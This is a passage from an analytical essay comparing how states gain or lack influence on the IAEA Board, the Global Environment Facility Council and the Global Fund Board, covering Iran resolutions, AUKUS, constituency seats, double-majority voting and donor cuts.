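The Board's demands have since had little effect on Iran. The Director General and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, a Persian text of the Director General's November 2026 report. On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a resolution calling for regular reports on Iran's uranium stocks, and the same day Iran declared that the Cairo agreement was over. A year later the Agency still had no information on Iran's declared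 material and facilities, apart from the Bushehr power plant.

Iran lobbied developing members before the votes. Iran International reported in November 2024 that Iran's foreign minister had phoned his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan and asked them to block a Western resolution. In June 2026 he wrote to the foreign ministers of all the Board's members, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. That month's resolution passed by 21 votes to three, according to an IAEA statement cited in Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). It did not refer Iran to the Security Council, although Western officials had discussed doing so, as reported in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The sponsors may have left out a referral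 to win over abstainers or to leave room for talks.

The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. One member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to the Associated Press report *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Under the Statute, a state loses its vote once it owes two years of contributions, unless the General Conference excuses it.

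The Statute sets no deadline for reporting a breach, and the Board took about four months to report Iran in 2005–06 and 15 months in 2025–26. The report then goes to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that after the 2006 report, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. In 2026 Russia and China opposed the referral itself. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). He is probably right about sanctions, since either country can veto them. A large Board majority therefore had an effect in 2006, when the permanent members agreed, but seems unlikely to have one now.

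### AUKUS and the standing agenda item

In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a pact to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Australia has no nuclear weapons, and the submarines will not carry any, but their reactors will use highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Inspectors cannot easily check fuel inside a submarine at sea.

Under Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, a non-weapon state may take nuclear material out of normal safeguards for a military use other than weapons, once it has made an arrangement with the Agency. The arrangement covers matters such as how long the material stays outside safeguards and what the state must report. The Agency has no right to approve or reject the military project itself. No state had used the article when the three governments announced AUKUS, and the Agency's Director General warned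 that October that the pact could set a precedent for others that want nuclear submarines (PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021)).

China has kept AUKUS on the Board's agenda since late 2021. Any member of the Agency can do the same with another subject, even without a seat on the Board, because the rules require the Director General to include requested items in the provisional agenda. This call-in right is stronger than those on many boards because a single state can use it. However, the Board may delete an item, so a majority could stop the debate. A state that is not on the Board also needs an invitation to attend the meeting.

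At the September 2026 meeting, Britain replied to China on behalf of the three partners, complaining that the item "has never enjoyed consensus" and adds time and cost to the Board's work (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). It said the partners had briefed every regular Board meeting since 2021 and would continue to do so. They give these updates under "Any Other Business", which lets them inform the Board without accepting China's description of the issue. They might have briefed the Board anyway, but silence would look bad when China raises the subject at every meeting.

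There is much less sign of delay. The partners still plan to begin rotating British and American submarines through Australia in 2027. The recurring debate did not deter South Korea either. In 2026 it formally told the Agency that it wanted to start consultations on its own Article 14 arrangement, and the two held their first technical consultation that October.

At the November 2026 meeting, China argued that the Board and all member states should decide how the Agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the Agency already has authority to negotiate such arrangements. Under the procedure that Britain describes, Australia and the Secretariat will first agree on the terms in confidential talks, and the result will then go to the Board "for appropriate action". This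 phrase could mean that the Board must approve the arrangement, which would give it real leverage over the timetable. It could also mean that the Board only takes note of the arrangement, in which case members could comment only after the terms were settled.

The case is an imperfect test of what excluded states can do, because China is a nuclear-weapon state with a designated seat and can bear the consequences of annoying the United States at every meeting. A small country that relied on American aid would have the same right to request an agenda item but far more reason not to exercise it.

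### The American walkout of 1982

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the Board condemned the attack. In September 1982 a proposal at the General Conference to suspend Israel's membership rights failed to win the necessary two-thirds majority. Israel's opponents then asked the Conference to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which required only a simple majority. The Conference did so by 41 votes to 39, with five abstentions.

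The American delegation walked out. The United States, which paid about a quarter of the Agency's regular budget, suspended its participation while it reviewed its membership, and Congress made further payments conditional on Israel's right to participate fully. The United States returned in February 1983, after the Director General had confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

The United States had lost a vote that it could not veto, and within five months it had the assurance it wanted. The dispute concerned an ally's rights, not an American nuclear facility, and it took place in the Conference, where every member has a vote. If a board majority tried to impose something burdensome on the United States itself, the United States would presumably react at least as strongly.

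The Statute lets a member withdraw by written notice, with no waiting period, and the member owes its budget contribution only for that year. Washington's leverage still had limits, because the United States relied on the Agency to check that other countries were not building bombs. A long absence would have damaged a system that served American interests.

Most excluded states could not make a similar threat. Their contributions are small, and leaving the Agency would not free them from inspection. When North Korea gave up its membership in 1994, the Agency maintained that the country's safeguards agreement, which the NPT required, remained in force.

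### A majority without jurisdiction

The non-weapon majority can therefore do little more than comment on the weapon states' own programmes. It could pass a resolution that deplored an arsenal or asked for more inspections, but the weapon state would have no obligation to comply. More seats for excluded states would not change this. Even if the 1999 amendment came into force and all 43 members of the enlarged board voted for such a resolution, it would not be binding.

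The majority does have some indirect power over weapon states. It influences how well the Agency works everywhere through the Director General's appointment and the budget, and 12 members can block either. If the Board does have a right to approve Article 14 arrangements, it also has some influence over weapon states' projects with non-weapon partners. It would be difficult to use these powers to restrain a weapon state without weakening the inspections that protect everyone else.

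The Board also leaves privileged states alone for reasons other than a lack of jurisdiction. It needs no inspection rights to condemn an attack on a nuclear plant, and after Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, the Board and the Conference adopted about ten resolutions against Israel. That count comes from Iran's ambassador, who complains in TRT Haber's *İran, nükleer denetimlerin durma nedenini ABD ve İsrail saldırılarına bağladı* that the Board's resolutions of November 2025 and of June and September 2026 do not mention the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. He has an obvious interest in making the comparison, but it is fair. The Board had the same power to comment as in 1981, but this time the United States was both an attacker and a sponsor of the resolutions, and no majority formed to condemn it.

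The votes of non-weapon states count for much more when the Board is judging another non-weapon state. Britain, France, Germany and the United States have proposed the recent resolutions on Iran, and they need the votes of non-weapon states to pass them. Governments that fear a neighbour's nuclear programme may think this is reason enough to want a seat. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both on the Board for 2026–27, can help decide what Iran must declare to inspectors, but they cannot make the United States declare anything about its warheads.

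## The Global Environment Facility Council and its constituencies

Developing countries on the GEF Council can block any decision on how the GEF spends its money, but they cannot decide how much the donors, the privileged states in this case, contribute. They gained this blocking power in 1994, when governments rewrote the rules of the fund, which the World Bank had run as a pilot. Non-weapon states face a similar limit on the IAEA Board, where they hold most of the votes but have no jurisdiction over nuclear arsenals.

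### The 1994 restructuring

France proposed an environmental fund in 1989, and the pilot began in 1991 with about $1 billion. The World Bank administered it and shared the projects with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN Environment Programme. *Principles or Principals?* (Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney, 2011) describes how the pilot worked. The governments that had paid in, called "Participants", oversaw it. There were initially 21, and each gave at least four million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account). They met twice a year and decided by consensus, but managers at the three agencies approved the projects. The World Bank's Executive Board, where a country's votes depend on its share of the Bank's capital, had set up the pilot and controlled its rules.

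Developing countries had other objections besides their lack of votes. They trusted the UN agencies more than the World Bank. But in December 1991 the donors secured a guideline that reserved about 70 per cent of projects for investment, the Bank's speciality, and left 30 per cent for UNDP's technical assistance. Many developing countries also cared more about clean water, sewage and soil erosion than about the global problems that donors wanted to address. They asked for an independent fund with one vote per country.

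Developing countries had a fairly strong bargaining position, because the climate and biodiversity treaties being negotiated for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio would have been worth little without them. Both treaties and the summit's action plan called for the fund to be restructured. In March 1994 representatives of 73 countries accepted a new founding text, the Instrument, whose preamble calls for governance that is "transparent and democratic in nature".

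Under the Instrument, the World Bank hosts the GEF and manages its money but no longer runs it. Any UN member can join without contributing. A Council of 32 Members sets policy and approves projects. Sixteen Members come from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Developing countries got a voting rule that counts countries and contributions separately, rather than one vote per country.

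Marcoux and colleagues expected the new rules to move money towards recipients' priorities and away from the World Bank, but in what they call an early draft, they found no dramatic change of either kind. The Bank's role has shrunk a great deal since. According to the World Bank's *GEF Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025), the Bank had 57 per cent of funding approvals in the pilot and 8 per cent in the period that began in 2022, when 15 newer agencies together had 46 per cent. The 1994 rules were not the only cause of this decline, but it was the Council that began admitting other agencies in 1999.

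### How a constituency works

GEF (2024) lists 179 countries in 32 constituencies. The 16 developing-country seats cover 127 countries, and the 14 developed-country seats cover 37, including six states in Central Asia and the Caucasus that share a seat with Switzerland. China, Iran and eight donors each have their own seat. The largest constituency has 17 members, among them Indonesia, the Philippines and Tuvalu.

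Countries form the constituencies themselves, and the Council confirms them. A country that wants to join one needs the agreement of its existing members. If it cannot find a constituency that will accept it, it can ask the GEF's chief executive officer (CEO) for help, but the CEO cannot force a group to admit it. The GEF could therefore have states that belong to no constituency, just as the IAEA has states that belong to no area.

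Each constituency appoints a Member, who speaks and votes for it, and an Alternate, who takes over when the Member is absent. Terms last three years unless the constituency decides otherwise. Eight West African countries share one seat: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. In January 2024 their Member was Jeanne Akakpo of Benin and their Alternate was Ahou Kouadio of Côte d'Ivoire, according to an earlier list, also from GEF (2024). By June Kouadio was the Member and Isaac Acquah of Ghana the Alternate.

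Akakpo had served about 17 months. If every country in the group held the seat for that long, each would get it about once every 11 years. With full three-year terms, each would get it once every 24 years, or once every 51 years in the 17-member Pacific group.

The United States does not have to share its Council seat, so it appoints its Member and Alternate without consulting another government and can reappoint them as often as it likes. In June 2024 its Member, Abigail Demopulos, had served for two years and its Alternate, Rob Wing, for nearly five. Its officials have time to learn the procedures and the history of each dispute, whereas a West African Member may leave soon after learning them.

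The other seven West African governments have a limited role in meetings. The Council's rules of procedure, reprinted in GEF (2024), allow every country to send someone to "observe". Representatives of civil society and of Indigenous Peoples may "attend", which means the chair can invite them to speak. An environmental charity can therefore have a better chance of addressing the Council than the government of Togo, unless Togo holds the seat or its official is one of the Member's two advisers.

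The Secretariat sends papers with policy implications to each country's focal point, the official who deals with the GEF, and allows at least a week for comments. Governments can also lobby their Member directly. But the rules require a constituency to consult its countries only when it appoints someone. Whoever notifies the Secretariat of a new Member must confirm that the constituency agreed to the appointment after consulting all its countries.

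If a constituency's countries cannot agree on an appointment, the sitting Member stays. If that person is unavailable, the seat remains empty, and the GEF's Conflict Resolution Commissioner tries to broker a solution. Unless the constituency has chosen another method, it can settle the matter by the Council's voting rule, which requires the support of 60 per cent of the countries, and those countries must also account for 60 per cent of the contributions. In the West African constituency, at least five of the eight countries would have to agree. One country could still block the appointment if it had given more than 40 per cent of the group's contributions, however small the total.

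When countries in a constituency disagree about a project or policy, their Member can cast each country's vote separately. For example, Ghana could vote yes and Nigeria no. This protects a dissenting government only in a formal vote. When the Council decides by consensus, the Member alone presents the constituency's views, and a dissenting government depends on another country's representative to mention its objection.

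### What the evaluation found

The GEF commissioned an evaluation of its own governance, *Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009). Pérez del Castillo interviewed 31 of the 32 Council Members, as well as officials from a sample of 30 countries not on the Council. Seventy-six per cent of interviewees thought the seats were geographically balanced. But 74 per cent of recipient countries were dissatisfied with how constituencies worked, as were 87 per cent of recipient countries not on the Council.

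Countries complained that their constituencies seldom met and passed on little information, and that Council Members did not take their needs into account. Some constituencies were too big or too varied to agree on a common position. In many, the country with the most votes held the seat permanently. The GEF gave each constituency $2,000 for meetings, which the countries considered far too little.

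Pérez del Castillo recommended guidelines for rotating each constituency's seat equally among its members. He also suggested that the Council could review single-country seats and limit how many countries one Member may represent. The latter changes would have meant taking seats from large donors, China or Iran, or enlarging the Council, and 84 per cent of members wanted to keep the same number of seats. There were ten single-country constituencies in both 2009 and 2024, while the Pacific group grew from 14 countries to 17.

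The Council changed its appointment rules in 2024 to require confirmation that everyone was consulted, but the rules still do not require rotation. The evaluation is 17 years old and some groups may run better now, but a government that feels ignored by its Member still has little recourse between appointments.

### Consensus and the double majority

If the Council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, any Member may require a formal vote. Under the current rule, set out in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), a proposal then needs the support of 60 per cent of all participating countries, and those in favour must also account for 60 per cent of all contributions since the pilot. Unlike the Global Fund, the GEF does not divide its Council into two voting groups of equal size, and the 16–14–2 division of seats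 does not affect the count.

In the count by country, a proposal needs the votes of 112 of the GEF's 186 participants, so 75 can block it. The 127 countries represented by developing-country seats can reach 112 or block any proposal by themselves. The developed countries and the former communist states have 52 votes, too few to block. The 127 and 52 come from a list of 179 countries that is older than the total of 186, but adding all seven extra countries to the 52 would bring it only to 59.

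According to the World Bank's report, donors had pledged about $24.9 billion by September 2025, of which they had paid all but $1.2 billion, or about $23.7 billion. A proposal therefore needs the support of donors that have given about $14.2 billion, and donors that have given more than $9.5 billion can block it. A donor with 15 per cent of the total would need partners with more than another 25 per cent to block a proposal, so it would take three donors of that size.

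| Group | Seats | Countries | Can block by countries (75 needed)? | Can block by contributions (over 40% needed)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | 16 | 127 | Yes | No |
| of which Africa | 6 | 54 | No | No |
| Developed countries | 14 | 37 | No | Yes |
| Central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 2 | 15 | No | No |

African states need 21 more votes to block a decision. The Caribbean constituency has 16, so the African states would also need a third partner, such as the Indian group, which has six countries. China, alone in its constituency, has one vote in the count of countries, while the Member for the Pacific group casts 17. Developing countries' financial contributions carry little weight. In October and November 2025, Japan deposited promissory notes worth roughly $150 million, while India paid in $4.7 million.

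Both percentages apply to the whole membership, whereas the IAEA counts only members present and voting. A country that abstains or stays away therefore has the same effect as one that votes no, even if it is undecided and only wants to avoid offending either side.

As of 2011, the Council had never held a formal vote (Pérez del Castillo 2009; Marcoux et al. 2011), and there is no sign that it has held one since. The Council came "to the brink" of a vote over the Resource Allocation Framework, which divided funds among countries partly by how well each was likely to use them. The United States, Britain and France pushed for the scheme. Germany and the Netherlands sided with the developing countries against it, but the Council adopted it without a vote. Some of Pérez del Castillo's interviewees remembered it as a decision that a minority had forced through without proper discussion.

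The double majority rule affects which projects reach the Council even when no vote is held. Staff know that either side could block a project, and Marcoux and colleagues report that staff routinely drop proposals before the Council sees them. The rule's influence is therefore hard to measure, because most of the projects it has stopped do not appear in the Council's records.

The GEF Council can reach consensus without every member agreeing. The chair decides when it has been reached, and the CEO, who chairs the discussion of projects, also runs the Secretariat that proposes them. According to GEF (2026), the Council approved 16 projects worth $141.4 million at its June 2026 meeting in Samarkand. The United States formally opposed three of them, in Eritrea, Sudan and Zimbabwe, citing its policies on matters such as human rights. It declined to join the consensus on four others, including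 one in Uzbekistan, the host country, because of its "America First foreign policy". The Council approved all seven and recorded the American position in footnotes.

The United States could have tried to force a formal vote. The rules allow a vote only at the meeting after the Council receives the motion in writing, and in this case that meeting would have been in late January 2027. If the chair had accepted that there was no consensus, the United States could have delayed the projects by nearly eight months, but it would have needed support from other large donors to defeat them. It may have wanted only to put its opposition on record.

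### Calling in a project

GEF projects pass through two main checks. The Council first approves an outline as part of a work programme. The responsible agency then prepares the full project, which the CEO must endorse before the agency can give final approval. Between Council approval and CEO endorsement, Members may have a chance to comment. For six of the 16 projects approved in June 2026, the Council asked to see the draft final documents, with four weeks for Members to send concerns to the CEO. The United States had opposed or declined to support three of the six.

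Under paragraph 31 of the Instrument, at least four Council Members (an eighth of the Council) can have the Council review a project if they believe it is inconsistent with the Instrument or GEF policies. The Instrument does not require them to prove the inconsistency first. The CEO must submit the project to the next Council meeting and may endorse it only if the Council finds it consistent.

This call-in is stronger than an ordinary delay because it reverses the default outcome. Normally the project goes ahead once the CEO endorses it, without another Council decision. After a call-in, it stays on hold until the Council makes a positive finding. If the Council had to vote on that finding, either 75 countries or donors with over 40 per cent of contributions could stop the project by withholding support. Four Members can therefore give a larger minority the chance to stop a project, though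 they cannot stop it alone.

A project called in just after the June 2026 meeting would have waited until January 2027, and some projects could lose partners or matching funds in that time. Any four Members can use the rule, but recipients have less reason to because the grants go to them or their neighbours. To use it in June 2026, the United States would have needed three other Members, and eight donors have seats of their own.

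A single Member can delay decisions that the Council takes between meetings. The CEO can circulate a proposal under a no-objection procedure and must allow at least two weeks for replies. One objection puts the proposal on the agenda of the next meeting. If it involves money, at least 22 of the 32 Members must reply, so 11 who do not reply can also delay it. In 2009 some Members complained that the Secretariat was deciding too many important questions by mail. Any one of them could have objected, though objecting regularly might have annoyed the other Members.

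### The ninth replenishment

Donors refill the GEF's trust fund every four years in negotiations called replenishments, which the World Bank and the CEO chair outside the Council. Participants agree on each donor's contribution, programming priorities and policy recommendations. According to the draft resolution for the ninth replenishment (World Bank (2025)), the participants approve the resolution, then the Council endorses it, and finally the World Bank's Executive Directors adopt it. The final decision therefore rests with a board that uses the weighted voting developing countries had objected to in the pilot.

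Recipients have a small place in these talks. In 2009 the Council decided to admit four representatives of recipient countries and two of civil society. According to GEF's *Summary of the Co-Chairs* (2026), donors met in Bonn in January 2026 with recipients representing Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and small island states. The recipients could argue about priorities, but each donor government decided its own pledge.

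Donors initially pledged $3.9 billion for 2026–30, about a quarter less than the $5.3 billion for the previous four years and the smallest replenishment since the fourth. Tsioumanis, Muzurakis and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of the 71st GEF Council Meeting and Eighth GEF Assembly*, report that several Council Members expressed disappointment in June 2026. The Council still endorsed the package. Developing countries had more than enough votes to reject it, but doing so would not have raised the pledges and might have delayed the money.

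The package aims to send 35 per cent of the money to the least developed countries and small island states, and 20 per cent to Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Several Members welcomed these targets. Members also warned that the private finance donors want to attract must not replace grants and cheap loans. It is hard to tell whether the targets resulted from recipients' arguments or from what the donors already wanted.

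Donors can also attach conditions. Marcoux and colleagues report that in the negotiations of the early 2000s, some donors threatened to withhold money unless the Council adopted their policies, including a unit to rate how well recipients would carry out projects. Opponents had enough votes to block the unit but gave way. In Pérez del Castillo's interviews, 74 per cent of interviewees thought that the replenishment talks largely determined the Council's strategic objectives, but donors told him that the Council did not simply approve the results. Both accounts can be true because the Council can revise details without risking a donor's contribution.

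The double majority gives donors and recipients a veto each, but donors can use theirs more often because they lose less by it. Their money stays in the fund when they block a project, while recipients who block a package lose grants they need.

Donors can also pay less without losing much formal power, because the voting rule counts everything a country has given since the pilot. If a donor with 15 per cent of all contributions gave nothing to the ninth replenishment and the others paid in the full $3.9 billion, its share would fall only to about 13 per cent. A new donor that gave $500 million would have less than 2 per cent. In June 2026 Council Members stressed the importance of a new working group on the GEF's structure, oversight and donor base. If the group finds new donors, they will need many years to match the voting weight of the existing ones.

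## The Global Fund Board and its two voting groups

The Global Fund, like the GEF, counts the votes of donors and recipients separately, but a donor's vote does not grow with its contributions. Its Board has 20 voting members with one vote each, ten in a donor group and ten in a group of *implementers*, the Fund's word for those who receive its grants and carry out the programmes. A proposal needs two-thirds of each group, so four members of either group can block it.

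### Who has the 20 votes

The bylaws in Global Fund (2022) reserve eight voting seats for donors and seven for developing countries. Each of the six World Health Organization regions has one developing-country seat, and Africa has a second. Non-state members have the other five voting seats. Business, private foundations, NGOs from developed countries and NGOs from developing countries have one each, and the fifth represents people living with HIV and communities affected by tuberculosis or malaria.

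Donors share seats much less than recipients do. France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States each have their own seat. The two seats for sub-Saharan Africa represent 46 countries, according to the African Constituency's *Africa's Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026).

The non-state seats make the two groups equal in size. Business and foundations sit with the eight donors, and the NGOs and affected communities sit with the seven developing countries. Rivers (2014), in *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board*, explains that from the start "donor" and "implementer" were euphemisms for rich and poor countries and their perceived allies. This is why even NGOs from rich countries vote with the implementers. Rivers founded Aidspan, a Nairobi organisation that monitors the Fund.

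These non-state allies matter more to the developing countries than to the donors. A motion can pass the donor group with seven of the eight donor seats, even if business and the foundations vote no. If the NGOs and communities vote no in the implementer group, a motion passes there only if all seven developing-country seats support it. To block a motion, the three non-state implementers need one developing-country seat to join them, while business and the foundations need two donors.

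The communities' seat at first allowed its holder to comment but not vote. Aidspan reported that the Board gave it a vote at the meeting that approved the fourth round of grants. The NGO and communities delegations now prepare together before meetings, though they do not always agree on a position. GFAN (2025), a guide from the Global Fund Advocates Network, describes how they then lobby donors and governments and sometimes settle amendments before the Board meets. Developing-country governments may find this work harder. Rivers reported that their representatives more often arrived badly prepared, mostly because they had few support staff, and that this reduced their influence.

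### The arithmetic of Article 7.6

Under Article 7.6 of the bylaws, the Board must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, any voting member may call for a vote, and the motion needs two-thirds of those present in each group. When all ten members of a group attend, a motion needs seven of their votes, so four members can block it. When six, seven or eight attend, three can block it.

A motion can therefore fail with 16 of the 20 votes, if all ten donors but only six of the ten implementers support it. It can pass with 14 votes if seven come from each group.

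Because the rule counts everyone present, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If one of ten implementers abstains, a motion still needs seven of the other nine votes, but if that member leaves the room, the motion needs only six. A government that wants to stay neutral therefore has to be absent, whereas on the IAEA Board it can abstain.

A quorum also requires a majority of each group, along with the Chair or Vice-Chair. Five members of one group could therefore stop a meeting by staying away, but they would have no reason to do so to block a single motion, since four can vote it down.

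The implementers can also block any attempt to remove their veto. The Board may amend the bylaws at any time, and the bylaws set no special threshold for amendments. A motion to abolish the separate counts would need the votes of seven implementers, so four could defeat it.

In 2014 Rivers proposed replacing the separate counts with a single two-thirds vote of all Board members. This would have raised the blocking minority from four to seven and let ten united donors pass a motion with the support of only four implementers. None of the six comparable organisations he examined had a rule as restrictive as the existing one. He argued that the separate counts had been necessary at first to establish that rich governments must not push through whatever they wanted, but that everyone accepted this by then. But donors may have accepted it partly because the rule left them no choice. The 2022 bylaws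 still require separate counts.

### When silence counts as consent

The Board can also act under a no-objection procedure, for example by email between meetings. Under this procedure, ordinary motions pass unless four members of either group object. A motion not to fund something passes unless four members of each group object.

| Motion | What stops it | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Any motion put to a vote at a full meeting | 4 members of either group | It fails |
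| Ordinary motion, no-objection procedure | 4 objections in one group | It passes |
| Motion not to fund, no-objection procedure | 4 objections in each group, 8 in all | It passes, and there is no grant |

The ordinary procedure favours whoever proposes the motion, because members who are busy or undecided count as supporters. This helps a country whose grant the Secretariat recommends. Four donors can still stop the grant if they object before the deadline.

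The rule for refusals favours withholding money. If all ten implementers object to a refusal but only three donors do, the refusal stands, so seven donors can uphold it by doing nothing. Ten donors likewise could not overturn a refusal with only three implementers, but implementers are much more likely to object, so donors usually decide the outcome.

The reversal probably harms implementers less than it seems to. At a full meeting, four of them could vote down a motion to refuse a grant, but the country would still have no money until a motion to approve it won seven votes in each group. The default is no grant under either procedure. Under the email procedure, implementers lose the chance to keep an application open while they look for support.

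*Casting a Vote Against (Some) Electronic Voting* (Garmaise, 2010) describes two such refusals. Within a few months, the Board accepted Secretariat recommendations not to continue funding a tuberculosis grant in Sri Lanka and an HIV grant in Zanzibar. Some delegations objected to each decision, but too few to block it. A delegation sent its objection and its reasons in the same email, so others might already have decided by the time they read the reasons. Garmaise suggested holding a teleconference on controversial decisions, or at least allowing several days of discussion before the vote. Either would have helped the objectors, who needed time to persuade donors.

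### The Chair and urgent decisions

The Chair and Vice-Chair have no vote, and the posts alternate between the groups every three years. In June 2026 the Board chose Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, as Chair from late October, with Javier Hourcade Bellocq of the communities delegation as Vice-Chair, according to Global Fund (2026). Both serve in a personal capacity, so Solberg does not speak for Norway.

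The alternation of the Chair between the two groups matters most between meetings. The Chair and Vice-Chair can together take decisions they consider too urgent for the normal procedures, and if they disagree, the Chair decides. They must tell the Board immediately, explain the urgency and report fully at the next meeting, but the bylaws do not require the Board to confirm the decision. The group that supplied the Chair therefore has an advantage in an emergency, and the other group has to wait up to three years for its turn.

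### Deadlocks over appointments

The clearest case of blocking came in 2006, when the Board met in Guatemala City and failed to choose an Executive Director to run its Secretariat. Rivers, in *Board Plans Special Meeting After Failing to Choose an Executive Director*, reports that 334 people applied and five were shortlisted. After more than 20 hours of discussion over four days, two candidates were well ahead. Michel Kazatchkine, France's AIDS ambassador, had the support of nearly all the donors and about half the recipients. Michel Sidibé, a Malian official at the UN's AIDS programme, had the support of nearly all the recipients and about half the donors.

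Michel Sidibé and Michel Kazatchkine each had roughly 15 of the 20 votes, but neither had the required seven in each group. About half of each group would have accepted either man, but the others would not change their votes. Development Today's *Donors blocked African candidate* (2006) presented the result as a defeat for Sidibé, but recipients blocked Kazatchkine, the French candidate, in the same way. The Board started a new search and chose Kazatchkine in February 2007, so the recipients who opposed him had delayed his appointment by about three months.

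In 2009 the Board failed to elect a Chair. It was the implementers' turn to provide one, but the only declared candidate, a minister in a government with a poor record on civil liberties, seemed to have only minority support among them. Rivers (2009), in *A Board in Search of a Chair*, also blames a bylaw that required the Chair to be a sitting Board member, which ruled out some alternatives. With the implementers divided, the Board asked the incumbent, Rajat Gupta, to stay on, although he represented business and so belonged to the donor group.

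Opinions differed on whether deadlocks were a fault. An Aidspan commentary on the 2006 failure called it an embarrassment that came from one of the Fund's greatest strengths. To avoid another deadlock when choosing an Executive Director, the Board approved a procedure in 2016, which it kept for 2026 (Global Fund, 2026). Members rank the candidates by points until one remains, then vote yes or no on that person. If the vote fails, the threshold for approval falls in steps that the Board added in 2017.

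| Step | Needed to appoint | Blocking minority | Implementers that ten united donors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | 7 of 10 in each group | 4 in either group | 7 |
| First fallback | 14 of 20, with 6 of 10 in each group | 5 in either group, or 7 overall | 6 |
| Second fallback | 14 of 20 | 7 overall | 4 |
| Third fallback | 11 of 20 | 10 overall | 1 |

A candidate with ten donors and five implementers, about what Kazatchkine had in 2006, would fail at the first fallback and win at the second. One group can now block an appointment for good on its own only if none of its ten members supports the candidate; otherwise it can only delay the decision. Ten united implementers would likewise need only one donor at the last step. But a group that expects to win there has less reason to compromise earlier. The Board appointed Mark Dybul, an American who had led the Fund from 2013 to 2017,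 in autumn 2026, according to UA.News' *Dr. Mark Dybul to lead the Global Fund from 2027*. The ballots are secret, so no public count shows whether he needed a fallback.

Except on appointments, members mostly threaten to block decisions rather than actually block them. The Board rarely holds formal votes, and Rivers reported in 2014 that delegations had sometimes warned, in the Board and its committees, that they would organise a blocking minority if they did not get their way. Other members found this irritating. No member can block a decision alone, however rich it is. In February 2026 the Board approved $260 million for "catalytic investments", which pay for work that country grants do not cover well, including advocacy for groups at high risk of infection. *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* (Djoko Kamgain, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the United States did not support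 the decision. To block it, the United States would have needed three other members of the donor group to join it.

### Donors without a vote

The two groups of ten also made it hard to admit new donors. In 2017 China, India, Kuwait, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea gave money but had no place among the Board's donors. Garmaise, in *Non-Voting Seat for New Public Donors Created on Global Fund Board*, calculates that they had contributed about $504 million by 2016, including $317 million from Russia. Adding a voting seat for donors would have made the groups unequal, and giving the newcomers an existing donor's seat would have upset that donor.

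The Board used a non-voting seat instead. The seat had been reserved for a Swiss citizen living in Switzerland, apparently because Swiss law once required it, and the Fund no longer needed it for that purpose. In November 2017 the Board gave the seat to public donors that had each pledged at least $10 million in the current funding cycle and belonged to no voting constituency (Global Fund, 2017). The Board's size and voting rules stayed the same.

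The donors also discussed how newcomers could move from the non-voting seat to a voting constituency. Under their proposal, a government that gave at least $50 million in one cycle and pledged as much for the next would be guaranteed a place in an existing voting constituency. The Board did not adopt those figures, but it asked the donor group for a process based on contributions over two cycles. Under either approach, a newcomer would share one of the donors' eight seats, and the implementers would lose no seats. The Board described the non-voting seat as an interim measure, but it still exists.

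Some states that paid for the Fund could comment but not vote, because giving them a vote would have upset a balance that protected recipients. India was both a donor and a recipient. Rivers had argued in 2014 that the growing role of such countries was a reason to stop dividing the Board into two groups.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

As at the GEF, each donor decides its own contribution outside the Board. According to Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations*, the Global Fund allocated $13.1 billion to countries for 2023–25, then cut this by $1.43 billion, or about 11 per cent, because donors' money was uncertain. By the Board's meeting in May 2025, the United States had neither paid nor promised to pay the last part of its pledge.

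GFAN's *Global Fund 53rd Board Meeting* (2025) describes how the Secretariat put four ways of sharing a cut to the Board:

- Run the allocation formula again with less money, which would have cut many countries steeply.
- Cut every country by the same percentage, although many had already committed their funds.
- Divide the money according to new priorities.
- Cut each country's unspent money proportionately.

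The Secretariat preferred the last of these. Several Board members broadly agreed but warned that it could punish countries that had planned to spend slowly. Many tuberculosis grants, for example, had purchases scheduled for their second and third years. The Secretariat promised to adjust the results for such plans.

The Board did not vote on any of this. It voted only on its agenda and the terms of reference of the panel that reviews grant applications, and it held much of the discussion in closed session. Implementers could still influence how the cut was distributed by arguing their case. A motion to stop the cut would have needed the votes of seven donors as well as seven implementers, and even if it had passed, the Fund would still have lacked the money. The Fund's bylaws have no equivalent of the IAEA rule that takes away a member's vote when the member falls far enough behind on its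 dues.

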